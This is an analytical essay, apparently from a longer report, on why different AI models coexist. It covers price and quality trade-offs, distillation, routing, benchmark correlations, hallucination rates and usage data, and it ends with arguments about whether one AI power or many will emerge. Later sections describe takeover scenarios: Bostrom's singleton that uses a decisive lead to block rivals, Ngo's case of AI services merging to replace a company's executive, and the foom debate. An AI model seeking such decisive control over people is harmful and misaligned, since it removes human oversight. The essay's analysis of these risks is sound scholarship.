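At maximum effort, Muse Ember scores eight points less than Muse Wonder for about a fiftieth of the cost. Suppose the scores were the percentages of tasks completed. Over 100 tasks, Muse Wonder would complete eight more and cost $681 more, or about $85 for each extra success. A user who valued a completed task at $10 would choose Muse Ember, and one who valued it at $1,000 would choose Muse Wonder. So both models would have a niche even if Muse Wonder were better at every task.

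Speed creates another trade-off. Muse Ember begins its answer after about 7 seconds and Muse Wonder after about 27. A person waiting for a reply may prefer the faster model even if both are free.

A model can also lose its niche to one that is better on both quality and price. According to Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026), Muse Ember matches the best score of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost and scores higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna at any setting. To keep its users, Claude Haiku 5.5 would then need another advantage, such as being better at a particular task. Meta made this comparison itself, and the costs it used for Muse Ember were estimates.

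### Distillation and routing

Distillation gives a small model some of a large model's ability at a lower running cost. A developer trains the small model to imitate the large one's answers, or the probabilities it gives to each possible next token. These probabilities provide far more guidance than ordinary text, which shows only one continuation of each passage. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, used samples from its large R1 model to train models with as few as 1.5 billion weights. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* reports that one with 7 billion weights outperformed Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which were leading general models in 2024.

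Muse Ember also benefited from a larger model. TrustList's *Muse Ember* (2026) reports that, according to Meta, Muse Ember was the first model trained with the help of Muse Wonder Full. A large training budget can therefore improve a company's cheap models as well as its expensive one. This makes it harder for a rival to survive on low prices alone.

Distilled models are not always competitive. Meta distilled Muse Glimmer to 30 billion weights so that people could run it on their own computers, as Hugging Face (2026) explains. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* gives it an index score of only 6 and lists a price of $0.30 per million input tokens from companies that host it. Muse Ember scores 36 and costs $0.10. Muse Glimmer's remaining niche is users who want to keep their data private or adapt the model themselves, which they cannot do with Muse Ember because Meta has not released its weights.

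Routing between models exploits the difference in price by sending easy tasks to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. (The router in a mixture-of-experts model makes a similar choice inside a single model.) In one version, the cheap model tries every task and passes on those it fails. If it passes on a share q, the average cost with Muse Ember and Muse Wonder is

$0.14 + q × $6.95

When q is 30 per cent, the average cost is $2.23, compared with $6.95 for sending everything to Muse Wonder. Trying Muse Ember first saves money if it handles just over 2 per cent of the tasks. This assumes that recognising a failed answer costs nothing. Running a program can reveal many of its faults, but checking legal advice may cost more than using either model.

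Routing can also help specialised models, because users no longer need to know which model suits each task. It narrows the expensive model's niche to the work that cheaper models cannot do.

### Small specialised models in agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task in many steps, often by calling other software. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* argues that agents should do most of these steps with small models, meaning ones that can run on an ordinary consumer device. In 2025, these included most models with fewer than 10 billion weights.

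The argument is that an agent uses only a few of a general model's abilities. One step might extract a date from an invoice and another might put it into a fixed format, thousands of times a day. Neither step requires the ability to write poetry. A company can fine-tune a small model for such a step in a few hours on a graphics chip, and train it to produce only the format that the next program expects. It can also use the agent's records as examples for further training.

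The paper also sets out the opposing view that a large model generally understands language better than a small one of the same generation, which may help even with narrow tasks, for example when an invoice has an unusual layout. It therefore recommends using small models by default and large ones where general ability is essential. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, makes a similar recommendation and reserves large models for work such as complex reasoning, safety-critical judgements and combining information from very long documents.

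The investor Tunguz calculates that 84 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter, a market for AI models, come from cheaper models that are not state of the art. The six most popular of these deliver about 77 per cent of the best models' performance and cost 2.5 per cent as much as Claude Fable 5. The cheaper models' share of revenue is probably much smaller than their share of tokens. If all their tokens sold at 2.5 per cent of the price of the rest, they would bring in about 12 per cent of the revenue. These figures do not show how many of the cheaper models are specialised.

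That distinction matters because cheap general models compete directly with small specialised ones. In August 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that Qwen 3.8 27B, a general model with 27 billion weights, had come within one point of models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion weights on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index. Prices are falling quickly. Ten weeks after Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September, Muse Ember scored only one point less than Muse Spark 1.3 on the current index, at a seventeenth of the cost. Prices across the whole market fell less, since Claude Haiku 5.5 had already reached about the same score as Muse Ember at roughly three times Muse Ember's cost.

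Falling prices for general models shrink the niche for specialised ones because building and maintaining a specialised model has a fixed cost. Suppose this is $20,000 and the finished model costs $0.05 per task. If a general model costs $0.42 per task, a company recovers its investment in the specialised model after about 54,000 tasks. If the general model costs $0.14, the company needs about 222,000 tasks to break even.

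The specialised model will probably become cheaper to run as well, but that may not be enough to recover its fixed cost. If both prices halve, to $0.07 and $0.025, the saving per task also halves, and the company needs about 444,000 tasks to break even. A specialised model can then keep its niche on cost only if the fixed cost falls too or the number of tasks grows as fast as the saving shrinks. It would still be worth the fixed cost for an agent that repeats the same step millions of times a day, but not for a small firm with a few thousand invoices a year.

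## Whether today's leading general models occupy different niches

Small and specialised models can survive on price or on unusual data. The leading general models compete with one another for much of the same work, yet in November 2026 none of them led every test. There are three possible explanations. Perhaps no model can excel at everything (constraint). Developers may be able to build such a model but prefer to aim at different customers (choice). Or developers may have built many models that were worse all round, which nobody now uses or hears about (selection). The explanations lead to different predictions:

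| Explanation | If a developer improves a weak skill on the same budget | If researchers also count withdrawn and unreleased models |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Another skill gets worse | The trade-off remains |
| Choice | Other skills need not get worse | The pattern follows developers' aims |
| Selection | Other skills need not get worse | The trade-off weakens or disappears |

### One common factor in test scores

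Models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how models ranked on 17 standard tests (benchmarks) and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests. The median was 0.79 for pairs of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs of different kinds, though one passage of the write-up swaps these two figures.

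An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, computed the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. This sum, which Epoch AI calls general capability, gave every benchmark a positive weight and captured about half of the variation. A second, much smaller dimension was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at tasks that require many steps on a computer but relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models.

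The method always gives the second dimension both positive and negative weights, so the opposite signs for computer tasks and mathematics are not by themselves evidence of a trade-off. The second dimension's weights must be orthogonal to the first's, which are all positive, and this is only possible if some of them are negative.

The strong common factor does not rule out a trade-off either, because differences in budget can hide one, just as differences in food supply can among birds. Suppose developers A and B each release a model every year and double their budgets each time. A always spends 60 per cent of its budget on coding and 40 per cent on mathematics, and B does the reverse.

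| Year | Budget | A's coding | A's mathematics | B's coding | B's mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| 3 | 40 | 24 | 16 | 16 | 24 |

Across all six models, the rank correlation between coding and mathematics is 0.83, higher than Epoch AI's median. But within each year, the model that is better at coding is worse at mathematics, and a customer in year 3 chooses between that year's two models.

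Epoch AI acknowledges this problem. One of its benchmarks includes models from 2019 to 2025, and models released years apart rank in the same order on almost any test. Researchers studying niches would need correlations among models on sale at the same time, which could be much lower. The number of dimensions they find also depends on which tests and models they include. *ADELE technical blog* cites a 2023 study that found three underlying abilities in language models and another from the same year that found only one.

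Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on every task, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and models improve at all of them because developers pay for all of that work. Epoch AI sees the second dimension as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

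In the deep world, leading models would be unlikely to occupy separate niches based on skill. In the contingent world they could, but only while no developer could afford to match all its rivals' skills at once.

### Where the leaders differ

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest overall score on the Artificial Analysis index, at 65. It is also among the most expensive and slowest models, at $26.54 and 44 minutes per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second when it was released. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that Astra beat Fable 5.2 at scientific research tasks, at building interactive 3D scenes and, by 79 to 75, at planning and acting in the physical world. Fable 5.2 stayed ahead in physics reasoning and factual knowledge.

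Some of these leads are small. When people compared the 3D scenes in blind tests, Astra scored 1318 points and Fable 5.2 scored 1271. On the usual scale for such ratings, that 47-point gap means people would prefer Astra's scene about 57 per cent of the time, so many customers would hardly notice the difference.

The ranking also depends on who chooses the tasks. In early October 2026, Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* had Google's Gemini 4 Argon ahead of GPT-6 Astra by 68.9 to 63.1 per cent. Later that month, Artificial Analysis (2026) had GPT-6 Astra ahead by 57 points to 50 on an index that gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. If one model were clearly better at everything, it would rank first on any mix of tasks.

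The models differ most in how often they guess. When a model fails to answer a factual question correctly, it may give a wrong answer, a partial answer or none. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of these failures that are wrong answers. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 59 per cent. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

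These rates don't measure how often a model is right. The table below combines them with the models' other scores to estimate how each model would do on 100 questions. The other scores for Fable 5.2 come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 |
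| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |

Fable 5.2 gets 21 more questions right than Gemini 4 Carbon and about 7 more wrong. Carbon is therefore the better choice when a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a correct one does good. That might be true for a lawyer checking citations, but it would not be for someone playing a quiz. This niche barely shows in the overall index, which gives guessing a weight of only 5 per cent, so the 55-point gap in guessing between Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra changes the index by less than three points.

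A model with fixed knowledge faces a trade-off between getting more answers right and getting fewer wrong. If it has a 30 per cent chance of being right on each of ten questions, guessing gives about three correct answers and seven wrong ones, while declining gives none of either. But developers choose how readily a model guesses, and a model that knows more can do better on both counts. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, released early in 2026, had a hallucination rate 38 percentage points lower than its predecessor's and also took first place on the overall index.

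Developers' rules create other differences. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 very hard tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3 per cent and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4, although Astra did badly at software engineering. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored only 10.1 per cent overall but was the best at biology. Kan and colleagues think this is probably because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refuse more biology tasks for safety reasons. If so, the two companies could remove Neon's lead in biology by changing their policies.

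### Who uses which model

Customers may ignore differences that appear in tests, or choose models for reasons that no test measures. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, by Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, examined worldwide app-store data on seven AI assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. It found that major product launches tended to coincide with growth in the whole market, with little evidence that one leading assistant took users from another.

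The researchers attribute the assistants' survival to three business strategies. ChatGPT had about 79 per cent of the market, with moderate revenue per user. Gemini had about 12 per cent and earned little directly, but it supports Google's other products. Claude had under 1 per cent and earned more than 40 times as much per user as Gemini. These figures come from *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (2026), an announcement by the University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business, where one of the researchers works. If the shares count users and Claude's was half a per cent, Claude would earn about 1.7 times Gemini's app revenue, so a small share of users can still be a substantial niche.

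The three assistants may therefore occupy different niches in the market. But Gemini's place depends partly on Google's ability to offer it to people who already use its products, which requires no trade-off in what models can do. The data also cover only mobile apps, so they leave out companies that build models into their own software.

Today's leading general models may coexist because the market is growing, not because they occupy different niches. In a fast-growing market, an assistant can lose share and still gain users. A launch can also slow competitors' growth without shrinking them, by attracting people who would otherwise have joined them. To detect this, researchers would have to estimate how fast the competitors would have grown without the launch. Cohen and colleagues expect each strategy to face new risks when growth slows and capital becomes scarcer.

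Some users switch for reasons unrelated to ability. In February 2026, millions of people moved towards Claude after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI's number of active users stayed roughly flat, according to Daniel McCarthy, one of the researchers. Anthropic could keep such users even if ChatGPT were better at every task.

People use different models for different tasks. Tunguz (2025) reports that OpenAI was the only company on OpenRouter for which science made up a significant fraction of use, and suggests that academics adopted ChatGPT early and kept using it out of habit. Empirical Economics of AI, summarizing *State of AI*, reports that role-play accounted for 52 per cent of the use of open models and programming for 15 to 20 per cent. Users may prefer open models for role-play because they are cheap or have fewer restrictions, so this use does not show that they are better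 at it.

These data have other limits. Buteau explains that the task labels come from about 0.25 per cent of prompts and responses, and only from customers who agreed to share them. OpenRouter warns that its token counts do not measure users or spending, and that models differ in how many tokens they use. A verbose model can therefore appear more popular than a concise one.

The split in usage between open and closed models has also changed quickly. Open models had about 30 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2025. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that by June 2026 they had 69.1 per cent of the tokens that could be matched to a named model. If open and closed models do occupy separate niches, the boundary between those niches is not fixed.

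### When competition rewards being different

Competition can make it worthwhile to use a different model, even a worse one. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) analyses a game between people who use AI to produce things such as advertisements or art. Each type of product has a value, and people who produce the same type split that value or drive down the product's price.

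Raghavan makes two main assumptions about the AI tools. The first is that users cannot change which types a tool favours over others. The second is that, within that limit, they can adjust how often it produces each type to get any mix they like, for example by rewording their request.

In his simplest example, two people use the same tool and each chooses between two types of product, worth 3 and 2. If both choose the same type, they split its value equally.

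| Chance that each person produces the better type | Average payoff per person |
|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 1.5 |
| 80 per cent | 1.8 |
| 60 per cent | 1.9 |

Each person ends up producing the better type 80 per cent of the time. Either type then has an expected payoff of 1.8, so neither person gains by changing their mix. Both would be better off at 60 per cent, but each would then be tempted to produce the better type more often. Raghavan proves that, in general, more competitors make the products more diverse, but still less diverse than would be best for everyone. In this example, adding a third person lowers the figure from 80 to 68 per cent, and it approaches 60 per cent as the number of people grows.

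People can also diversify by using different tools. Raghavan tested this with Scattergories, a word game in which players name something that fits a category and starts with a given letter, and score only if nobody else gives the same answer. Rewording a request changed a language model's answers only a little, but switching models changed them a lot. The best model depended on the number of competitors, and the results suggested that weaker models would still attract some users. A model with unusual answers can be useful because most people are using another one.

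This resembles character displacement, since in both cases being different helps by reducing overlap with competitors. But the medium finches of Daphne Major lost some of their ability to open *Tribulus* seeds when they evolved smaller beaks. A person in Raghavan's game only produces the better type less often, and the AI tool loses no ability. The developer of a popular tool could therefore remove a rival's niche by making the tool's answers more varied.

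Raghavan's game also applies only when similar products reduce each other's value. An advertiser loses if a competitor runs the same slogan, but a company that translates a contract for its own use loses nothing if another company's model would produce the same translation. The game's players are also users, not developers, so developers will diversify their models only if enough users pay them to.

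Competition can also lead companies to converge while a trade-off still exists. Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Market Games for Generative Models*, study platforms that choose which AI model to offer. Users go to the platform whose model suits them best and divide equally if there is a tie. A platform's payoff is its share of users multiplied by the quality they receive. In one example, two platforms serve two groups of equal size:

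| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality for group A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Quality for group B | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

When only models 1 and 2 exist, one platform offers model 1 and the other offers model 2, and they earn 0.45 and 0.40. When model 3 arrives, both platforms switch to it and earn 0.42 each. Model 2 is still better for group B, but a platform that offered it would attract only that group and earn 0.40. Average quality falls from 0.85 to 0.84. So a model can fall out of use even if it is the best one for some users, just as a microbe can lose to a generalist that is worse at using the microbe's main food.

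### Closing a gap

Programming shows how strongly a large market attracts competitors. The share of OpenRouter's tokens used for programming rose from 11 per cent in May 2025 to about 50 per cent that November, according to *State of AI*. Claude models had been known for their strength in coding. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra equalled Claude Fable 5.1 on a set of coding tests at about 60 per cent of the cost.

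Google had long been behind in coding, so its progress is a useful test of whether a developer can catch up in one area without getting worse in others. In October, Gemini 4 Carbon came within three points of Claude Opus 5.5 on the coding tests. It scored nine points higher overall than Gemini 4 Argon, released a month earlier, at almost the same cost per task. It also did better at office work and gave more correct answers to factual questions. It was clearly worse only in its hallucination rate, which rose from 4 to 11 per cent.

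Three weeks later, Gemini 4 Neon matched Anthropic's best models at coding. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gives it 59 points, compared with 58 for both Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. Neon cost $6.86 per task, while Opus cost $12.61 and Fable $15.47. Neon also did slightly better than Carbon at office work and at reasoning about images. But it scored 0.8 percentage points lower than Carbon on the very hard tasks of Kan and colleagues, or about two tasks out of 206.

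Anthropic seems to have closed gaps too. The Claude models that Epoch AI analysed were relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. By November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had the highest score on a test of physics reasoning and on a test of office work with complex visual files, where it scored 57 per cent. These tests differ from Epoch AI's, but the results suggest that the earlier weaknesses reflected Anthropic's priorities more than a permanent limit.

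OpenAI's results fit a trade-off better. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model than Astra, scored two points higher overall than its predecessor but three points lower at coding. Most of the drop came from a test of answering questions about code, where it left out key facts more often. Astra gained five points overall but none at coding. A trade-off could have caused these results, but so could a decision to focus on other skills or a mistake in training.

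So far, developers' choices explain the differences in coding and biology better than trade-offs do. But if Google used more compute to train each new model, its gains would not rule out a trade-off, because more compute can improve every skill at once. Google has not disclosed how much compute it used for each model, so outsiders cannot correct for this.

Selection probably explains part of the pattern in price. Artificial Analysis highlights models that no other model beats on both cost and score. Among these, a better score always costs more, because any model that is both worse and more expensive than another is excluded. On 17 November 2026, the day before Neon's release, none of Google's models were in this group, yet people were still using them. A model that is worse on average score and cost can stay in use if it has a particular strength, such as a low hallucination rate, or an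 owner with many other ways to reach customers.

A developer could test whether models differ because of trade-offs or because of developers' choices by training several versions of a model with the same compute but different amounts of programming data, then testing them all on other tasks. To check for selection, it would have to include the versions it decided not to sell. In Foroutan and colleagues' experiments, extra text largely removed the trade-off between languages. If coding and other skills behave the same way, the leading models could become more alike as their developers' budgets grow.

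## What trade-offs do and do not imply about one AI power or many

Any conclusion about whether one AI system or many will hold power needs premises besides those about trade-offs. One model might replace the rest and put a single AI system, or its owner, in charge if no trade-off keeps the leading models different, while trade-offs that do keep them different might let many systems last and hold one another in check.

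### Models and decision-makers

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order in which one agency makes the decisions at the highest level. This agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine could be a singleton. In a multipolar world, several independent decision-makers hold significant power.

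A singleton can contain a huge variety of independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does. The number of AI models in use therefore does not reveal the number of powers, and any combination is possible:

| | One decision-maker at the top | Several independent decision-makers |
|---|---|---|
| One AI model | A world government runs everything on one model | Rival states each run copies of the same model |
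| Many AI models | A world government uses a different model for each task | Rival states each rely on a different model |

Dominating a market is not enough to make a company a singleton either. Governments could still tax, regulate or close a company that sold the only AI model anyone used.

### Why scarce chips may not protect a weaker model

Suppose model A is better than model B at every task. A type that is best at everything leaves its competitors nothing to live on, so A should displace B. But two people can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can have a comparative advantage, so B might survive.

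The argument depends on opportunity cost, which is the value of what a party gives up in order to do a task. The party with the lower opportunity cost has the comparative advantage. Suppose that A and B each run on 100 chips of their own and that there is plenty of work of both kinds. In an hour, one chip earns these amounts:

| | Programming | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | $100 | $40 |
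| Model B | $20 | $30 |

Moving one of A's chips from programming to translation gains $40 and loses $100, so each dollar of translation costs A $2.50 of programming, but costs B only 67 cents. B therefore has a comparative advantage in translation, although A is better at it. If A does only programming and B does only translation, together they earn $13,000 an hour. If B shut down and A divided its own chips equally between the two tasks, A would earn $7,000, so it seems worth keeping B.

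The result changes if B's chips can run A instead:

| What B's 100 chips do | What they earn in an hour | Total, with A's own chips programming |
|---|---|---|
| Run B for translation | $3,000 | $13,000 |
| Run A for translation | $4,000 | $14,000 |
| Run A for programming | $10,000 | $20,000 |

Running B is now the least profitable use of the chips. B's developer loses money if a chip costs more than $30 an hour, while A's developer can pay up to $100, or up to $40 once the programming work has run out. If anyone can rent chips, A's developer will outbid B's. Adding chips does not help B, because as long as any paid work remains, each extra chip also earns more running A. The chips are like the food that the better competitor uses up in the R* rule.

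These figures compare what the models earn per chip, and the model that earns more may give worse answers. Suppose A needs ten chips for a translation that B can do on one in the same time, and customers pay $1.20 for A's version and $1 for B's. Ten chips then earn $1.20 running A and $10 running B. B survives even though A's translations are better, but only because the models face a trade-off between quality and running cost.

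The debate over whether people will still have jobs alongside advanced AI depends on the same condition. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith imagines that the compute needed to run an AI doctor for an hour produces $1,000 of value, while a human doctor produces $200. If the same compute would produce $2,000 in electrical engineering, it makes sense to use it there and leave the medical work to the human. Time limits what people can do and compute limits what AI can do, as Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* explains, and nobody can turn a doctor's hour into compute.

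Smith accepts that the argument fails when both sides need the same scarce input. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they needed urban land for stables and people to look after them. Once motor vehicles arrived, owners could use that land and labour more profitably, and the number of horses collapsed. People could face a similar problem with energy, which is why Smith favours limiting how much energy and land data centres can use.

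*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, objects that the theory relies on simplifying assumptions that break down in unfamiliar conditions. For two AI models, the assumption most likely to fail is that each has its own chips. If both can run on the same chips, one could replace the other, which makes them more like a horse and a car than a doctor and a computer.

*On Comparative Advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage does not guarantee that human work will pay above any particular level. It also does not guarantee a model the revenue it needs to cover its compute. If B's chips cost $35 an hour, B loses money on translation even if no other model can use those chips.

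Some chips cannot be switched to A, the better model. A's developer may keep the weights private and be unable to buy or rent more computers, a government may forbid the use of a foreign model, or a phone may have too little memory to run A. Fradkin suggested that limited computing capacity could keep weaker models in use. This is plausible while each company can use only the chips it already has, but less so as companies buy and rent chips from one another.

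A shortage could then hurt the weaker models. In 2026, Clark, who writes an AI newsletter, reported the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that compute might become ten or more times as expensive in the coming years. Low-value uses, such as generating short videos, would no longer be worth the price. Patel expects the high prices to be temporary because robots should eventually make chips much more cheaply.

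### From the best model to a single power

Without trade-offs, one model could be best at everything, but that does not mean only one developer could build such a model. Two companies with similar budgets might produce equally good models or take turns in the lead.

A singleton requires a lasting lead that its holder can turn into control. Bostrom describes how this might happen: one agency makes a technological breakthrough, gains a decisive lead and uses its superior technology to stop others from catching up, especially in areas that matter for its security. Winning customers is a much weaker achievement, since a company can outsell its rivals and still be unable to stop them from training a better model next year.

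The faster AI progresses, the more a lead matters. Suppose a laboratory is always two months behind the leader. If ability doubles every four months, the follower has 71 per cent of the leader's ability. If ability doubles every week, the follower has about a quarter of 1 per cent. Neither figure depends on whether the models face trade-offs. A lead in one dangerous ability, such as breaking into computers, might also give its holder great power even if other models were better at translation.

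### One owner, many specialists

Trade-offs can keep many models in use, but one company can own them all. Suppose each of 100 tasks has its own best model. Customers would use 100 models whether 100 companies owned one each or one company owned them all.

One company may be able to own many models more cheaply than separate companies could. It can use a large model to train small ones, as Meta did with Muse Ember, and apply its data and research to every model it sells.

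Models with different owners may still depend on the same supplier. If 100 hospitals each fine-tuned a specialised model that ran on one company's computers, that company could raise its prices or withdraw the service from all of them. The hospitals would be safer with their own copies of an open model, because the developer could not take those back. But the hospitals' models would all be based on the same original and might share its faults.

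Control stays spread among many owners when something stops any one of them from acquiring everything, such as competition law, private data, national borders or the difficulty of managing a very large organisation. Even a singleton might choose to keep a variety of models. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might preserve different societies within it, so that a failure in one would not affect them all.

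### Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services

Many writers on AI have imagined an artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a single agent that pursues its own goals and improves itself. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that there would be little practical reason to build such an agent. He expected researchers to automate more and more of their own work, and to build AI systems that each provide a limited service, such as translating a book or designing a part. One of the services would be developing new services. Together, these services could eventually do anything that a general agent could, at a level far above human ability. Drexler called this model Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS).

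The theory assumes that learning one task helps only a little with very different ones. Drexler doubted that training one network on everything was the best way to teach a system both witty conversation and skilful driving. He expected better results from components that each learn one thing in depth and that many systems can use. For example, children rarely chase balls into the road, so a system trained only on driving may not learn to expect it. That knowledge could come from a component that has a definite job but need not be narrow, such as one that has learned how people behave in many settings, including playgrounds.

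In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed that such services might replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he thought that unified systems would eventually outcompete separate services, because dividing up the work also has drawbacks. To write his essay, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote, and he could not see how separate services would share that task. People also use the same mental faculties for most of what they do, and he argued that if many services needed similar faculties, combining them would be more efficient.

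Ngo also described how a collection of services could become a single power. Suppose one AI system gives a company strategic advice, others carry it out, and the chief executive can no longer improve on the advice or its execution. Competition would push the company to remove the executive and join the systems, perhaps with an instruction to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

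The success of large language models counts against part of Drexler's theory. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 essay by Matthew Barnett, took the theory to imply that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task, although Barnett allowed that Drexler may not have meant this. Training from scratch for each task is wasteful if adequate performance takes 10^25 arithmetic operations of training. Training one general model, called a foundation model, and then fine-tuning it for each task takes much less computation.

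In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), Drexler acknowledged that training a model on everything at once had "proved unexpectedly powerful" and that he had not foreseen how strong and general language models would become. He still expects specialisation to grow, now because of cost. Because training compute rises roughly with the square of a model's size, the compute for one model with 500 billion weights could train many smaller ones:

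| Number of models | Weights in each | Weights in total | Training text in total, if the models share none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 billion | 0.5 trillion | 1 |
| 100 | 50 billion | 5 trillion | 10 |
| 10,000 | 5 billion | 50 trillion | 100 |

The first three columns use Drexler's figures, and the last is derived from his assumption that training text increases in proportion to model size. The small models could store up to 100 times as much information in total, and each would be far cheaper to run. But they would need 100 times as much training text or have to share most of it, which would make them less specialised. A problem may also require more ability than any model with 5 billion weights has, and 10,000 such models would not necessarily solve it. Drexler partly allows for this by having large general models understand the problem and direct the specialists. He also lists costs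 other than compute, such as finding experts to choose the training data and check the results.

The assumption that transfer is limited may be correct, even though the conclusion drawn from it has held up poorly. Longpre and colleagues found that combining languages in one model saved little training compute, but a developer with a large enough budget can still pay to train a broad model.

Drexler's prediction about how people would use AI has been more accurate. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his later review of his work, he observes that systems made of several components have become dominant. OpenAI's first protein test, for example, combined GPT-6.2 with specialised models. However, a system's components can also all be copies of one general model with different instructions, which requires no trade-off between models.

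Readers of Barnett's essay disagreed about whether copies of one model are many AIs or one. One commenter argued that all copies of GPT-4 had the same memories and much the same values, so there were millions of AIs only in a trivial sense. Barnett replied that instructions could change a copy's values and that the copies did not work together towards long-term goals. Developers now often run copies in teams, which makes the question easier to test. Researchers could give two copies to users with opposed interests and see whether each serves its own user or both favour a common aim. If copies reliably serve their own users, one model could support many independent powers.

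CAIS did not predict that ownership would be dispersed. Another commenter recalled Drexler saying that he could easily imagine the whole collection of services on one floor of the AI company DeepMind's building. Barnett agreed that the theory allowed for this, and thought foundation models made it nearly certain that a few organisations would dominate development. A third commenter doubted that one company could find and serve ten thousand uses of AI without becoming so large that it struggled to control itself and its product teams behaved like separate firms under a government. Drexler later argued that hospitals, universities and engineering departments have expertise that AI companies lack, which points towards more owners.

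### Hanson and Yudkowsky on general ability

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have debated a more dramatic route to a single power. One of their main questions was whether a single AI project could improve so fast that it overtook the rest of the world, which they called "foom". According to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, they began in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias and debated in person in June 2011.

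Whether one AI power or many emerges depends partly on whether the skills that make up general ability improve together. Hanson expected general ability to require much subject-specific knowledge and many special-purpose components. Different companies would supply these, so a project that built everything alone would fall behind one that bought from specialists. His view assumes a trade-off in effort, since work that improves one skill does little for the rest. On this view, there will likely be many AI developers, because no single project can progress much faster than the economy that supplies its parts.

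Yudkowsky thought that a better basic design could improve a wide range of abilities at once. For example, he attributed the difference between people and chimpanzees largely to a better brain design. Hanson thought people had gained a one-off advantage from being able to accumulate knowledge through culture. If Yudkowsky was right, the trade-off between skills would be weak, and one project with a better design could pull ahead in many fields at once.

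In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky presented a program that plays the board game Go as evidence for his side. The original AlphaGo had used two neural networks, one to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network and learned by playing against itself, without human games. It reached a superhuman level in three days, using four of Google's specialised chips. DeepMind had needed neither centuries of human knowledge about Go nor components from many other companies.

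Hanson replied that programmers had long had simple, general tools that achieved superhuman results on particular problems, such as sorting a list, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He still expected a system as broad as the human economy to need complex combinations of many tools, and he didn't think one more tool was much evidence either way. His objection was reasonable, because the trained program could only play Go, even if its method could apply to other games.

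Large language models are better evidence, because a single trained model can write, translate and program. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later discussion of their predictions, one commenter recalled Hanson's theory as implying that deep learning could not produce intelligence, because each skill would need its own engineering. Hanson might not accept that summary, but today's models acquire many skills with far less separate engineering than his view suggests. This favours Yudkowsky's view that abilities develop together.

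Progress in one AI skill does not fully carry over to others. Epoch AI's analysis of test scores gave weak evidence that developers have to work on each skill separately, and Google's long lag in coding suggests the same.

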